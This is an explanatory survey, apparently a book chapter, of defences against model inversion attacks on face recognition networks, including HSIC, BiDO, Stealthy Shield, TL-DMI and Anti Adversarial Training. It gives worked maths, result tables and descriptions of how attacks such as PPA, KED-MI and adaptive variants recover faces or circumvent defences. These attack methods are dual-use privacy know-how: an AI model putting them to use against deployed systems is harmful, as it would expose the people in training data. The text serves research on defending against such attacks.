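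Penalising a layer's dependence on the input still conflicts with the task, because a layer that determines the label must depend on the input. The label term offsets this penalty, so the result depends on the balance between λₓ and λ_y.

### Computing HSIC for four photographs

Peng and colleagues tried two measures of dependence. Constrained covariance is the largest covariance between a function of X and a function of Z when both come from a limited class of functions. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, combines the covariances of many such pairs. A small HSIC therefore limits the covariance of any single pair, and *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) uses this limit to derive its guarantees.

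HSIC starts from a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two examples. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they move apart. Suppose a batch contains four photographs, each described by two numbers: 0 or 1 for the person, and 0 or 1 for the lighting. With σ at about 0.85, each difference halves the similarity. The kernel matrix K for the inputs is then

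| | Alice, day | Alice, night | Bob, day | Bob, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, day | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alice, night | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bob, day | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bob, night | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Let L be the matrix for a representation that keeps only the person. Its entries are 1 for two photographs of the same person and 0.5 otherwise. HSIC compares the patterns in the two matrices:

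HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

Here N is the number of examples, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H is the centring matrix, which subtracts each row's and column's average and adds back the overall average. In this example, centring subtracts 0.5625 from every entry of K, leaving 0.4375, −0.0625 or −0.3125. After centring, the entries of L are 0.25 or −0.25. Multiplying the centred matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.75, and dividing by 3² gives an HSIC of 0.083.

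For the labels, Peng and colleagues use a linear kernel, which is 1 for the same person and 0 otherwise. The same calculation gives

| What Z keeps | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Z,Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Person and lighting | 0.132 | 0.167 |
| Only the person | 0.083 | 0.222 |
| Only the lighting | 0.083 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the lighting lowers the input penalty and raises the label reward. With mutual information, the label reward would be 1 bit in both of the first two rows. The HSIC reward is higher in the second row because photographs of the same person are then identical in Z, as they are in Y.

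According to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), HSIC with a suitable kernel is zero only when the variables are independent, and it is much easier to estimate from samples than mutual information. But HSIC also depends on distances, as *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) notes. If the network multiplied the person coordinate by 0.1, HSIC(X,Z) would fall from 0.083 to about 0.001, even though the next layer could recover everything by multiplying by 10. The label reward would shrink by the same factor, which discourages the network from scaling down in this way. But a low HSIC does not limit the number of bits that leak, whereas a low penalty in the variational bottleneck does.

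### One training step

On CelebA, a training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 64 photographs and run the network on them, saving the representation at each chosen layer.
2. Compute a 64 × 64 kernel matrix for the photographs, one for the labels and one for each layer.
3. Calculate HSIC between each layer and the photographs, and between each layer and the labels.
4. Add the weighted HSIC terms to the task loss, then adjust all the network's weights to reduce the total.

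The extra computation grows with the square of the batch size, or with its cube for constrained covariance, but it is small compared with the computation needed to run the network.

Small batches cause a problem for the label term. A random batch of 64 photographs from a set covering 1,000 people contains only about two pairs that show the same person. The formula also compares each photograph with itself, and these comparisons outweigh the matching pairs by at least about 16 to 1. The label term then mainly rewards the network for making all 64 representations different, even when two show the same person. The effect is much weaker in the four-photograph example because every person appears twice.

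### The results in 2022

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO against attackers who had the model's weights. One attack was Zhang and colleagues' generator search. Another, KED-MI, improves on that search by using the target model to label the public photographs that train the generator, and by looking for a distribution of faces for each person instead of a single face. The table shows the most accurate version of each defence on CelebA.

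| Training | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy, generator search | Attack accuracy, KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.21% | 16.73% | 75.93% |
| MID | 78.70% | 15.73% | 69.60% |
| BiDO, constrained covariance | 81.55% | 13.67% | 62.93% |
| BiDO, HSIC | 80.35% | 6.47% | 46.53% |

At the time, this was a clear improvement on MID. BiDO with HSIC still did better than MID at heavier settings, where task accuracy was about 54%. KED-MI succeeded 16.87% of the time against BiDO with HSIC, compared with 32.67% against MID. BiDO with constrained covariance did slightly worse than MID at that level.

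On MNIST's handwritten digits, KED-MI's attack accuracy rose from 42.52% without a defence to 51.75% with MID, but the standard deviations were 10 and 15 points, so the rise may be due to chance. Task accuracy fell from 99.94% to 97.42% with MID. BiDO with HSIC cut attack accuracy to 4.36%, a drop far too large to be due to chance, and kept task accuracy at 99.61%.

A third attack, on a different CelebA network, gave a less favourable result. BiDO with HSIC lowered attack accuracy from 36.90% to 30.25%, but it also lowered task accuracy from 69.27% to 61.14%. The MID model in this test had a penalty weight of zero, yet its attack accuracy was even lower, at 29.05%. Its task accuracy was only 52.52%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the changes MID makes to the network's last layer. A model can therefore become harder to invert by becoming less accurate, even with no penalty on information.

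### Which term does the work?

Peng and colleagues also trained CelebA models with one of the two terms removed and attacked them with KED-MI.

| Terms added to the task loss | Task accuracy, HSIC | Attack accuracy, HSIC | Task accuracy, constrained covariance | Attack accuracy, constrained covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.31% | 62.73% | 85.31% | 62.73% |
| Input penalty only | 0.83% | 0.67% | 85.04% | 63.40% |
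| Label reward only | 64.73% | 27.47% | 75.13% | 59.00% |
| Both | 76.36% | 31.40% | 74.53% | 48.73% |

With HSIC, the input penalty alone stopped the model from learning, the same failure Peng and colleagues had criticised in the earlier approach. The penalty's weight was probably too high, since Torp and colleagues later trained accurate models on FaceScrub with a hundredth of that weight and no label term.

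Adding the input penalty to the label reward raised task accuracy by almost 12 points and attack accuracy by about 4. Peng and colleagues say the model overfitted without the penalty. The penalty improved the trade-off, but this comparison does not show that it removed information an attacker needed. The constrained covariance results are better evidence of that, because adding the penalty there cut attack accuracy by 10 points and barely changed task accuracy.

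Attack accuracy against the undefended model was 62.73% here, compared with 75.93% in the main experiment, although the two models' task accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. Peng and colleagues do not explain this 13-point difference. It is almost half of the 29-point reduction they report for BiDO with HSIC, so a single pair of models is a weak basis for estimating how much the defence helps.

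BiDO also made models overconfident about strangers. *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) paired images of people a model had been trained to recognise with unfamiliar images. An ordinary model was more confident about the known person in 89.54% of pairs, compared with only 81.23% for a BiDO model. A face recognition system with this weakness could admit someone it should reject. Peng, Liu and colleagues suggest that BiDO discards information that helps a model spot strangers but isn't needed to tell known people apart. Further training on unfamiliar images, with a penalty for confident answers, largely corrected the problem.

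### Penalising only what the label does not explain

Another way to reduce the conflict is to penalise only what a prediction reveals about the input beyond the true label. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(X;Ŷ|Y). Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, prove that

I(X;Ŷ|Y) = I(X;Ŷ) − I(Ŷ;Y)

The proof uses the fact that the model computes its prediction Ŷ from X alone, so once X is known, the label Y gives no further information about Ŷ. The information that X and Y together give about Ŷ is therefore I(X;Ŷ). It also equals I(Ŷ;Y) plus I(X;Ŷ|Y), the information X adds once Y is known, and subtracting I(Ŷ;Y) gives the formula.

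Here Ŷ is a single label drawn at random according to the model's output probabilities. Suppose the model gives Alice a probability of 0.9 for one of her photographs and 0.7 for another, and gives the rest to Bob. For Alice's photographs, the conditional mutual information is about 0.05 bits. If both outputs were 0.8, it would be zero. It is also zero for a model that always names the right person, so the penalty no longer conflicts with perfect accuracy.

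But a model that gives the same answer for every input has a value of zero too. This contradicts Zhuang and colleagues' claim that minimising the quantity maximises I(Ŷ;Y), so the defence needs a separate limit to keep the output useful. The quantity also understates what an attacker learns from the full probabilities. An attacker who sees 0.9 instead of 0.7 knows which of the two photographs the model received, and so gains 1 bit of information.

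### Adjusting the output after training

Stealthy Shield changes the trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. For each person, the owner first averages the model's outputs over that person's validation photographs. The defence then handles each query in three steps.

1. It draws a person at random, strongly favouring those to whom the model gave a high probability.
2. It moves the output towards that person's average output. The total change in the probabilities can be at most ε times the output's entropy, so confident answers change little and uncertain ones can change a lot.
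3. It returns the adjusted probabilities, or only the top label if that is all the service provides.

For example, suppose the model gives Alice, Bob and Chris probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose also that its average output for each person is 0.90 for the right name and 0.05 for each of the others. With ε = 0.5 and the other settings Zhuang and colleagues used, the defence draws Alice about 95% of the time and returns 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. About 5% of the time it draws Bob and returns 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so the top label is wrong. Attackers tend to query artificial faces that the model classifies with low confidence, and these wrong labels can mislead their search.

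Zhuang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who could only query the model. The Mirror and C2FMI attacks use the model's full output probabilities. BREP and LOKT use only the top label. BREP moves a generated face away from the boundary where that label changes, while LOKT uses the labels to train substitute models, then attacks them with full knowledge of their weights. The table gives results for a large face recognition network trained on FaceScrub.

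| Defence | Task accuracy | Mirror | C2FMI | BREP | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| MID | 95.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| BiDO | 95.3% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| Stealthy Shield | 97.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

Stealthy Shield's advantage was largest against the attacks that use only the top label. It was barely ahead of BiDO against Mirror, and MID did better against C2FMI. On CelebA, Stealthy Shield cut LOKT's attack accuracy from 50.2% to 1.2%, but task accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.1%, about as much as with MID and BiDO.

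The attacks were not adapted to the defence. Zhuang and colleagues describe how an attacker could send the same image repeatedly, count the different answers and work back to the original output. They propose deriving the random draw from the image itself, so that repeating a query always gives the same answer. They did not test either the attack or the remedy.

Stealthy Shield gave much weaker protection in a later test on a model that recognises people by their irises. Liu and Zhu (2026) report the test in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*. They counted a reconstruction as successful only if both the target model and a separate classifier recognised the right person. With the defence, BREP's success rate barely fell, from 66% to 65.33%, and the success rate of an attack using the full probabilities fell from 90.67% to 82.67%. Task accuracy fell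 from 95.2% to 94%.

The defence gave more protection to a compressed version of the iris model, which stored its numbers at lower precision. It cut BREP's success rate on that model from 63.33% to 37.33%, but also lowered task accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. This may be because the uncompressed model was more confident, which would make its answers harder for the defence to change. Liu and Zhu set ε to 0.1 for the compressed model, while Zhuang and colleagues had used 0.35 to 0.8 in their main tests, so a higher setting might protect more but reduce accuracy further.

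Because Stealthy Shield needs no retraining, an owner can add it to an existing model, and in Zhuang and colleagues' tests it increased computing time by only 2.5% to 7.4%. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads or steals them can skip the adjustment and attack the original outputs. In split inference, the representation a phone sends to the server would reveal as much as before. BiDO changes the weights, so whatever protection it provides remains when an attacker has them.

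## Testing whether less dependence on the input means less leakage

MID and BiDO both penalise a network's dependence on its input, and both make model inversion harder. The penalties may also change the network in other ways, so these results do not prove that lower dependence protects people. In July 2026, Torp and colleagues argued that lower dependence does not explain the protection. They measured dependence in defended models, trained other models to memorise their data, and trained others on photographs with almost every pixel removed. They proposed instead that the defences push networks towards non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new photographs but are invisible to people and easily disturbed.

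### The models and the attack

Most of the experiments use ResNet-152, a deep image network, trained to identify the 530 people in FaceScrub from 224-by-224-pixel images. Torp and colleagues repeated many of them with the smaller ResNet-18 and with 1,000 people from CelebA. The attacker has the model's weights and runs the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), a generator search that works at this higher resolution and produces 50 faces for each target.

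Besides MID and BiDO, the experiments include TL-DMI, a defence based on transfer learning. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, start from a network trained on public images, freeze its early layers and train only the later ones on the private photographs. They add no penalty to the loss. They hypothesise that fewer weights will then hold private information.

PPA had an attack accuracy of 91.7% against a ResNet-18 when all 11.7 million of its weights were trained on FaceScrub, and 22.36% when only 8.9 million were. Both models had a task accuracy of about 91%, so a loss of task accuracy does not explain the difference.

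### HSIC in defended models

Torp and colleagues calculated HSIC, the measure that BiDO penalises, between the training photographs and the representation after each of ResNet-152's four main blocks. The scores are on a larger scale than those in the four-photograph example, so only comparisons between them matter.

| Training | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | HSIC, block 2 | HSIC, block 3 | HSIC, block 4 |
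|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.66 | 72.32 | 72.72 | 72.72 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.52 | 72.57 | 72.84 | 61.98 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.63 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.73 | 72.52 | 72.93 | 72.58 |
| BiDO, low-HSIC variant | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.16 | 1.26 | 9.31 | 71.81 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 69 points but left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO is designed to lower HSIC but raised it in every block, probably because its label reward had ten times the weight of its input penalty and, in small batches, mainly pushes the representations apart.

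Torp and colleagues tried to lower HSIC by removing the label reward and setting the input penalty's weight to 0.001. HSIC fell by at least 87% in the first three blocks, but attack accuracy was still 81.5%. They attacked only 75 of the 530 people in this test, so the choice of people may account for some of the 7-point difference from the undefended model. Attack accuracy was 81.7% on a ResNet-18 trained the same way, compared with 90.1% without a defence.

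This is good evidence that low HSIC in a network's early layers gives little protection, but much weaker evidence about the effect of low information. By the data processing inequality, block 4 cannot hold more information about the photograph than block 3 does, yet HSIC rises from 9.31 to 71.81 between them. The low-HSIC variant had probably learned to shrink its early representations, which lowers HSIC, and to enlarge them again later. In that case, the penalty reduced the measured HSIC without removing the information.

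HSIC may also be too insensitive to compare these models. BiDO's scores are nearly identical in all four blocks, which suggests that the score has a ceiling. Once all the photographs in a batch are far apart relative to the kernel's width, moving them further apart doesn't change the score. The undefended ResNet-152 is within 3% of this ceiling in every block, so a defence could remove a lot of detail without affecting the score, as long as different photographs stayed clearly different.

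ResNet-18 is further from the ceiling, with undefended HSIC scores of 63.5, 49.7 and 37.8 in the first three blocks. TL-DMI hardly changed those scores either (61.1, 50.3 and 36.3), but it cut attack accuracy from 90.1% to 24.0%, so its protection does not come from lower HSIC.

That result does not refute the hypothesis behind TL-DMI, however, because HSIC measures how much a representation varies with the photograph passing through the network, whereas Ho and colleagues' hypothesis is about what the weights store about the training data. A frozen layer can respond strongly to a photograph of Alice without having learned anything from her photographs.

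MID gives the strongest support for the view that dependence matters. It adds noise just after block 4, and HSIC there fell from 72.72 to 61.98. The network computes its answer from this block, which is the only one where the low-HSIC variant left HSIC almost unchanged. But TL-DMI protected people better than MID did, with an HSIC of 72.58 in that block, so low HSIC there is not necessary for low attack accuracy, though it may still contribute to MID's protection. Torp and colleagues did not report a model with low HSIC in every block, or an estimate of mutual information for any of the defences.

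### Memorising shuffled labels

If storing information about the training photographs were enough to make model inversion work, a model that had memorised all of them should be especially easy to invert. Torp and colleagues tested this by shuffling FaceScrub's labels at random, so that the label "Alice" covered photographs of unrelated people. A network can learn such labels only by memorising individual photographs. ResNet-152 gave the shuffled label for 99.6% of the training photographs but classified only 0.1% of the test photographs correctly.

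Attack accuracy is meaningless here because no label corresponds to a particular person. Torp and colleagues instead used another face recognition network, FaceNet, to measure how far each reconstruction was from the nearest training photograph with the same label. The average distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a model trained on the correct labels and 1.057 for TL-DMI. The reconstructions resembled the training photographs less than the reconstructions from any of the information-based defences.

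The failure is unsurprising, because a label that covers unrelated people has no common appearance to reconstruct. It shows that memorisation alone isn't enough for this attack to work, but not that the memorised photographs are safe. Someone who knew a photograph's shuffled label could guess that it was in the training data whenever the model returned that label. This would correctly identify 99.6% of members and wrongly flag only about 0.1% of other photographs, which is almost perfect membership inference. The model therefore held plenty of information about individual photographs, in a form that PPA could not use.

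### Removing 97.8% of the pixels

In the opposite experiment, Torp and colleagues limited what the model could learn from each photograph.

1. They placed a layer in front of a network that multiplied each pixel by a learned weight, with a penalty that pushed the weights towards zero. Training dropped pixels whose weights became very small.
2. They discarded the network and kept the list of surviving positions. It contained 2.2% of the pixels, or about 1,100 out of 50,176, and was the same for every photograph.
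3. They deleted all the other pixels from the training photographs and trained a new ResNet-152 on what was left.

Less accurate models are usually harder to invert, so they compared the result with an undefended model whose training they had stopped early. They also used IF-GMI, a stronger attack that adjusts the image generator's internal layers as well as its input.

| Training | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy, PPA | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
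|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| All pixels, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| 2.2% of pixels | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

Deleting the pixels lowered PPA's attack accuracy by 29 points, but stopping training early accounts for about 25 of those points. Attack accuracy was 54.6% against a ResNet-18 that kept 2.8% of the pixels, compared with 62.0% against a model stopped early.

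The number of pixels is a poor measure of information, though. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a well-chosen few can represent the rest, and about 1,100 pixels are enough to make a 33 by 33 picture. Telling 530 people apart takes only about 9 bits, while 1,100 colour pixels can carry thousands. The model's 91% accuracy shows that the surviving pixels do identify people. The experiment therefore shows that deleting most of an image gives little protection when what remains still identifies the person, but it doesn't test a model that has little information about its input.

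Torp and colleagues also use the result to criticise a type of theoretical guarantee, found in some recent work, that limits how precisely an attacker could estimate the training data from a model. The guarantee covers only unbiased estimates, which must be correct on average whatever the true value of the pixel. By this measure the deleted pixels are perfectly protected, because they had no influence on the model. Yet a generator that has learned what faces look like fills the gap between two patches of skin with more skin, which is a biased estimate and usually a close one. The guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't account for the prior knowledge that makes modern attacks work.

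Other ways of deleting pixels may protect people better. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (2024) found that erasing part of each training image made reconstruction harder, with a better trade-off against accuracy than existing defences. The erased location varies at random, which the paper identifies as important, and the model is never trained on a whole face. Torp and colleagues instead selected the pixels most useful for telling people apart and kept those same pixels in every photograph.

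The title of their paper states that reducing information dependency does not cause privacy. This is too strong as a general claim, because a model that gives the same answer to every photograph depends on none of them and gives an attacker nothing to guide the search. MID's information penalty also made this attack less successful at useful levels of accuracy, but the reason is still disputed. Settling it would require reducing the information in a model while keeping the kind of features it uses the same, and none of the three experiments did this.

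### Non-robust features

Torp and colleagues take their alternative explanation from research on adversarial examples, images changed slightly to mislead a model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that such changes work because models rely on real, predictive patterns that people cannot see.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 pixels are on average one brightness level (out of 256) lighter in photographs of Alice than in photographs of Bob, and that each pixel also varies independently by about 25 levels. Nobody could see this difference, but averaging over 10,000 pixels shrinks the random variation to a quarter of a level, so a network that used the average could distinguish Alice from Bob about 98% of the time. If someone darkened those pixels by one level in a photograph of Alice, the network would usually classify it as Bob.

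An attacker who inverted this network would learn to lighten 10,000 pixels by one level, but would learn nothing about what Alice looks like. The shape of Alice's eyes is a robust feature, because only a visible change to the image can alter it. A network that relies on eye shape resists small changes to its input, but inverting it also leads an attacker towards a face with the right eyes.

Attack accuracy is an imperfect test of this account because the classifier that judges the reconstructions may also rely on invisible patterns. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho and colleagues examined failed PPA reconstructions from FaceScrub models, meaning those that did not show the target person. An Inception-v3 classifier, the type Torp and colleagues used, still accepted 89.04% of them as the target, but it made the same mistake with only 0.94% of natural photographs of other people.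 Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial patterns that carry over from the attacked model to the classifier. Some of the 88.2% attack accuracy against the undefended model may therefore reflect non-robust features rather than a visible likeness.

### Predicting leakage from robustness

If the defences work by making models rely on non-robust features, the models that leak least should also be the easiest to mislead. Torp and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that search for small changes to each image that make the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks. The size of a change is the most that any pixel's value may shift, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

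Robust accuracy was at or near zero for every model, including the undefended ones, when changes to the image were the usual size of 0.031, or eight brightness levels. The experiments therefore used much smaller changes. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

| Training | Attack accuracy (PPA) | Robust accuracy, change of 0.00001 | Robust accuracy, change of 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, change of 0.0025 |
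|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 96.0% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.3% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 92.8% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |

TL-DMI, which leaked least, was by far the easiest to mislead. The largest change in the table is about two-thirds of one brightness level, and saving an image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round away the two smaller changes. These changes are better seen as a measure of how much a model relies on fragile patterns than as realistic attacks.

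Torp and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a model's attack accuracy from its task accuracy and its robust accuracy at the three sizes:

attack accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × task accuracy + b₂ × robust accuracy (0.0025) + b₃ × robust accuracy (0.0005) + b₄ × robust accuracy (0.00001)

R² measures how much of the variation between models a formula accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). This formula had an adjusted R² of 0.93, and a version that keeps predictions between 0% and 100% had a comparable score of 0.95. The average error was under 5 percentage points. Once the formula included robustness, task accuracy added almost nothing.

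The fit is impressive, but it uses five coefficients to describe 18 models, which came from two datasets and two networks. The formula also fitted less well when the attack accuracies came from IF-GMI, with scores of 0.63 and 0.84 for the two versions. Some pairs of models don't follow the pattern. On CelebA, a ResNet-18 trained with MID leaked less than the undefended one (38.6% against 63.4%) but had twice the robust accuracy at 0.0025 (16.8% against 8.4%).

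MID's robustness scores are hard to interpret. For ResNet-152 on CelebA at the smallest size, MID's accuracy was 72% to 73% under each of the four attacks, but it classified only 57.4% of images correctly under all four. BiDO's accuracy was about 75% under each attack and also under all four together. If MID's random noise was still active during the test, every extra attack gave the model another chance to make a random mistake, so part of its apparent fragility would come from the noise and not from the features it uses.

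The same three researchers tested the relationship more widely in October 2026. Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to recent defences and to ordinary training methods that were not part of the original fit, and the score dropped from 0.95 to 0.32. They then refitted the formula on the original types of defence, using adapted attacks and a different evaluation classifier, and it scored 0.74 on the models left out of the fit. Torp and colleagues had expected the relationship to fail for defences that obstruct the attacker's search, so the result is broader than they had claimed, although the fit is looser. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a rebuttal.

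Smith and colleagues also suggest a mechanism. A generator attack can change an image only in ways that the generator can draw. Robust models respond most to visible parts of a face, which a generator trained on faces can draw, so more of what these models reveal is useful to the attacker. But when Smith and colleagues measured how well each model's responses matched what the generator could draw, the score predicted leakage poorly, with an R² of 0.24 on the models used for fitting and 0.09 on the others. They point out that the measurement depends on the path a particular attack takes, which may explain the weak result, but the mechanism remains a conjecture.

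The explanation also implies that making a model more robust should make it easier to invert. Mejia and colleagues reported this in 2019 for older, low-resolution attacks. They used adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly label images that have been changed to mislead it. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on which classifier was used to evaluate the reconstructions. PPA succeeded less often against an adversarially trained model than against an ordinary one when measured with the usual evaluation classifier (67.6% against 82.3%), but far more often when measured with a classifier that was itself adversarially trained (93.4% against 46.3%). The second measurement may be skewed towards features that this classifier shares with the adversarially trained model. But the robust model's reconstructions were also closer to the real photographs in FaceNet distance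 (0.758 against 0.806), which involves neither classifier.

### Anti Adversarial Training

A correlation between robustness and leakage cannot show that non-robust features protect anyone. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method, Anti Adversarial Training (AT-AT), that deliberately makes a network rely on them. It minimises

loss(x, y) + λ × loss(x + δ, y′)

where x is a photograph, y is the correct name, y′ is a different name and δ is a tiny change to the photograph. One training step works as follows.

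1. Draw a photograph, say of Alice, and another name at random, say Bob.
2. Use the network's current weights to find a change δ that makes it more inclined to answer "Bob". For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, no pixel could move by more than 0.00015, about a twenty-fifth of a brightness level.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network answers "Alice" for the original photograph and "Bob" for the changed one.

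Adversarial training would teach the network to answer "Alice" for both photographs. Here the network must answer "Bob" for the changed photograph, which still looks exactly like Alice. The shape of her eyes doesn't help it do that, so it has to respond to the invisible change. Torp and colleagues kept λ at 0.04 in this experiment because a network that used only non-robust features could not recognise faces accurately enough.

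They trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and chose five at random to receive the extra term. Average attack accuracy was 84% for the ordinary models and 6.5% for the five trained with the extra term, a difference far too large to be chance. The AT-AT model in their main comparison reached 93.9% task accuracy, about two points below the undefended model and nearly three above TL-DMI.

The randomised comparison shows that the extra term causes the drop, but not that it works through non-robust features. The term might, for example, make the attacker's search harder without removing what the attacker is looking for. Results from the other attacks make this less likely. IF-GMI succeeded only 8.4% of the time on FaceScrub and 18.8% on CelebA, compared with 79.3% on CelebA without a defence. When Smith and colleagues adapted PPA, its success against AT-AT on FaceScrub stayed at 5.8%, but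 rose against every other model they tested on that dataset.

An AT-AT model has not necessarily forgotten its input, because an invisible pattern that identifies Alice is still information about Alice. In split inference, someone who received the representation might identify the person in a photograph as easily as before. Torp and colleagues tested AT-AT only against model inversion, so its effect on attribute inference and membership inference is unknown.

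AT-AT makes the model much less robust to small adversarial changes in its input. With a change of 0.00001, or one four-hundredth of a brightness level, robust accuracy on FaceScrub fell to 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended model. Attackers generally need the model's weights to find such changes, but those who can only send queries also benefit. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses only queries, and with a change of 0.0025 it reduced the AT-AT model's accuracy to 10.1%, compared with 89.4% for the undefended model. For a face recognition system that controls access to a building or an account, this could be a worse weakness than the one AT-AT fixes.

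Torp and colleagues say the trade-off can be adjusted through λ, but their results suggest that the useful range is narrow. Attack accuracy was already down to 9.9% at λ = 0.01, a quarter of the usual setting, and robust accuracy was zero at λ = 0.0005. Raising λ from 0.06 to 0.15 lowered task accuracy from 93.1% to 89.9% without reducing leakage further. In their October paper, Smith and colleagues call AT-AT "not a practical defense" and use it to show how much privacy a model can gain by giving up robustness.

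## Re-testing the defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against model inversion by running a published attack with its published settings. If the attack fails, there may be little information to recover from the model, or the attack may not suit that model. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues made simple changes to the attack and ran it again on the main defences, and most of the models leaked considerably more.

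### How an attack can fail while the information remains

A defence can disrupt a generator attack's search for a face without changing what the model has learned. Suppose the attacker minimises −ln p, where p is the model's probability for Alice. The gradient with respect to Alice's score, the number that the network converts into p, then has size 1 − p. At p = 0.6 the size is 0.4. But if training has made the model so confident that it gives 0.9999 to any face slightly like Alice's, the size is 0.0001 and the search almost stops. The attacker then doesn't find a much better likeness, even if one exists and the model would give it a higher probability.

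Attack accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on leakage, because a stronger attack may recover more. In the same way, new attackers could recover race from tweets after the training adversary had failed. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to past errors in adversarial robustness research, where defences repeatedly looked strong because the attacks used to test them could not optimise properly against them. Researchers in that field responded by using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, but tests of model inversion defences have mostly used fixed attacks.

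### What changed and what stayed the same

The experiments cover models trained in 13 ways, on two datasets and two network designs. The training methods include MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and AT-AT, as well as negative label smoothing, which makes a model overconfident, and random erasing, which blanks out part of each training photograph. Trap-MID, a trapdoor defence, trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern, so that the attacker's search ends at the pattern instead of a face. The experiments also include MixUp, an ordinary technique for improving accuracy that blends pairs of training photographs and their labels.

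Smith and colleagues kept the trained models and the image generator fixed. They tried two alternatives to the loss that the attacker minimises and let the search take larger steps. The attack was otherwise PPA, the generator search that Torp and colleagues had used in July. The table gives results for ResNet-152 and lists the highest of the three attack accuracies under "adaptive".

| Training | FaceScrub: task accuracy | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | CelebA: task accuracy | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
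|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Random erasing | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
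| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The undefended and TL-DMI models on FaceScrub are not the ones from the July experiments, so the two papers' figures should not be combined.

An adaptive figure cannot be lower than the standard one, because the standard attack is among the three. The undefended model also leaked more under adaptive attack, so the fairest measure of a defence is its advantage over that model under the same conditions. On FaceScrub, this advantage shrank from 72 points to 28 for negative label smoothing, from 42 to 10 for Trap-MID, from 67 to 51 for TL-DMI and from 43 to 38 for MID. BiDO's advantage grew from 7 points to 9. The defences that penalise dependence on the input lost little of their advantage, but none of them came close to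 preventing the attack.

MID did worse on CelebA, where it leaked more than the undefended model (78.1% against 69.5%) and was less accurate at its task. Reconstructions from the MID model were also closer to the real photographs in FaceNet distance (0.709 against 0.838), so the higher leakage does not depend on one evaluation classifier. With DenseNet-169, the other network, MID leaked slightly less than the undefended model (64.8% against 67.4%), but its task accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

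The same changes did not help every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to the stronger IF-GMI attack on the FaceScrub models, the attack's accuracy fell from 97.6% to at most 90.8% against the undefended model, and from 38.0% to about 30% against MID. The only large gain was against negative label smoothing, where accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. An evaluator therefore has to try several attacks and settings on each defence, and might still miss the best combination.

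### Negative label smoothing

Negative label smoothing is a small change to the training labels. When a model that tells three people apart trains on a photograph of Alice, its target is normally (1, 0, 0): all the probability on Alice and none on Bob or Chris. Smoothing by a factor α mixes this with an even split:

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α / number of people

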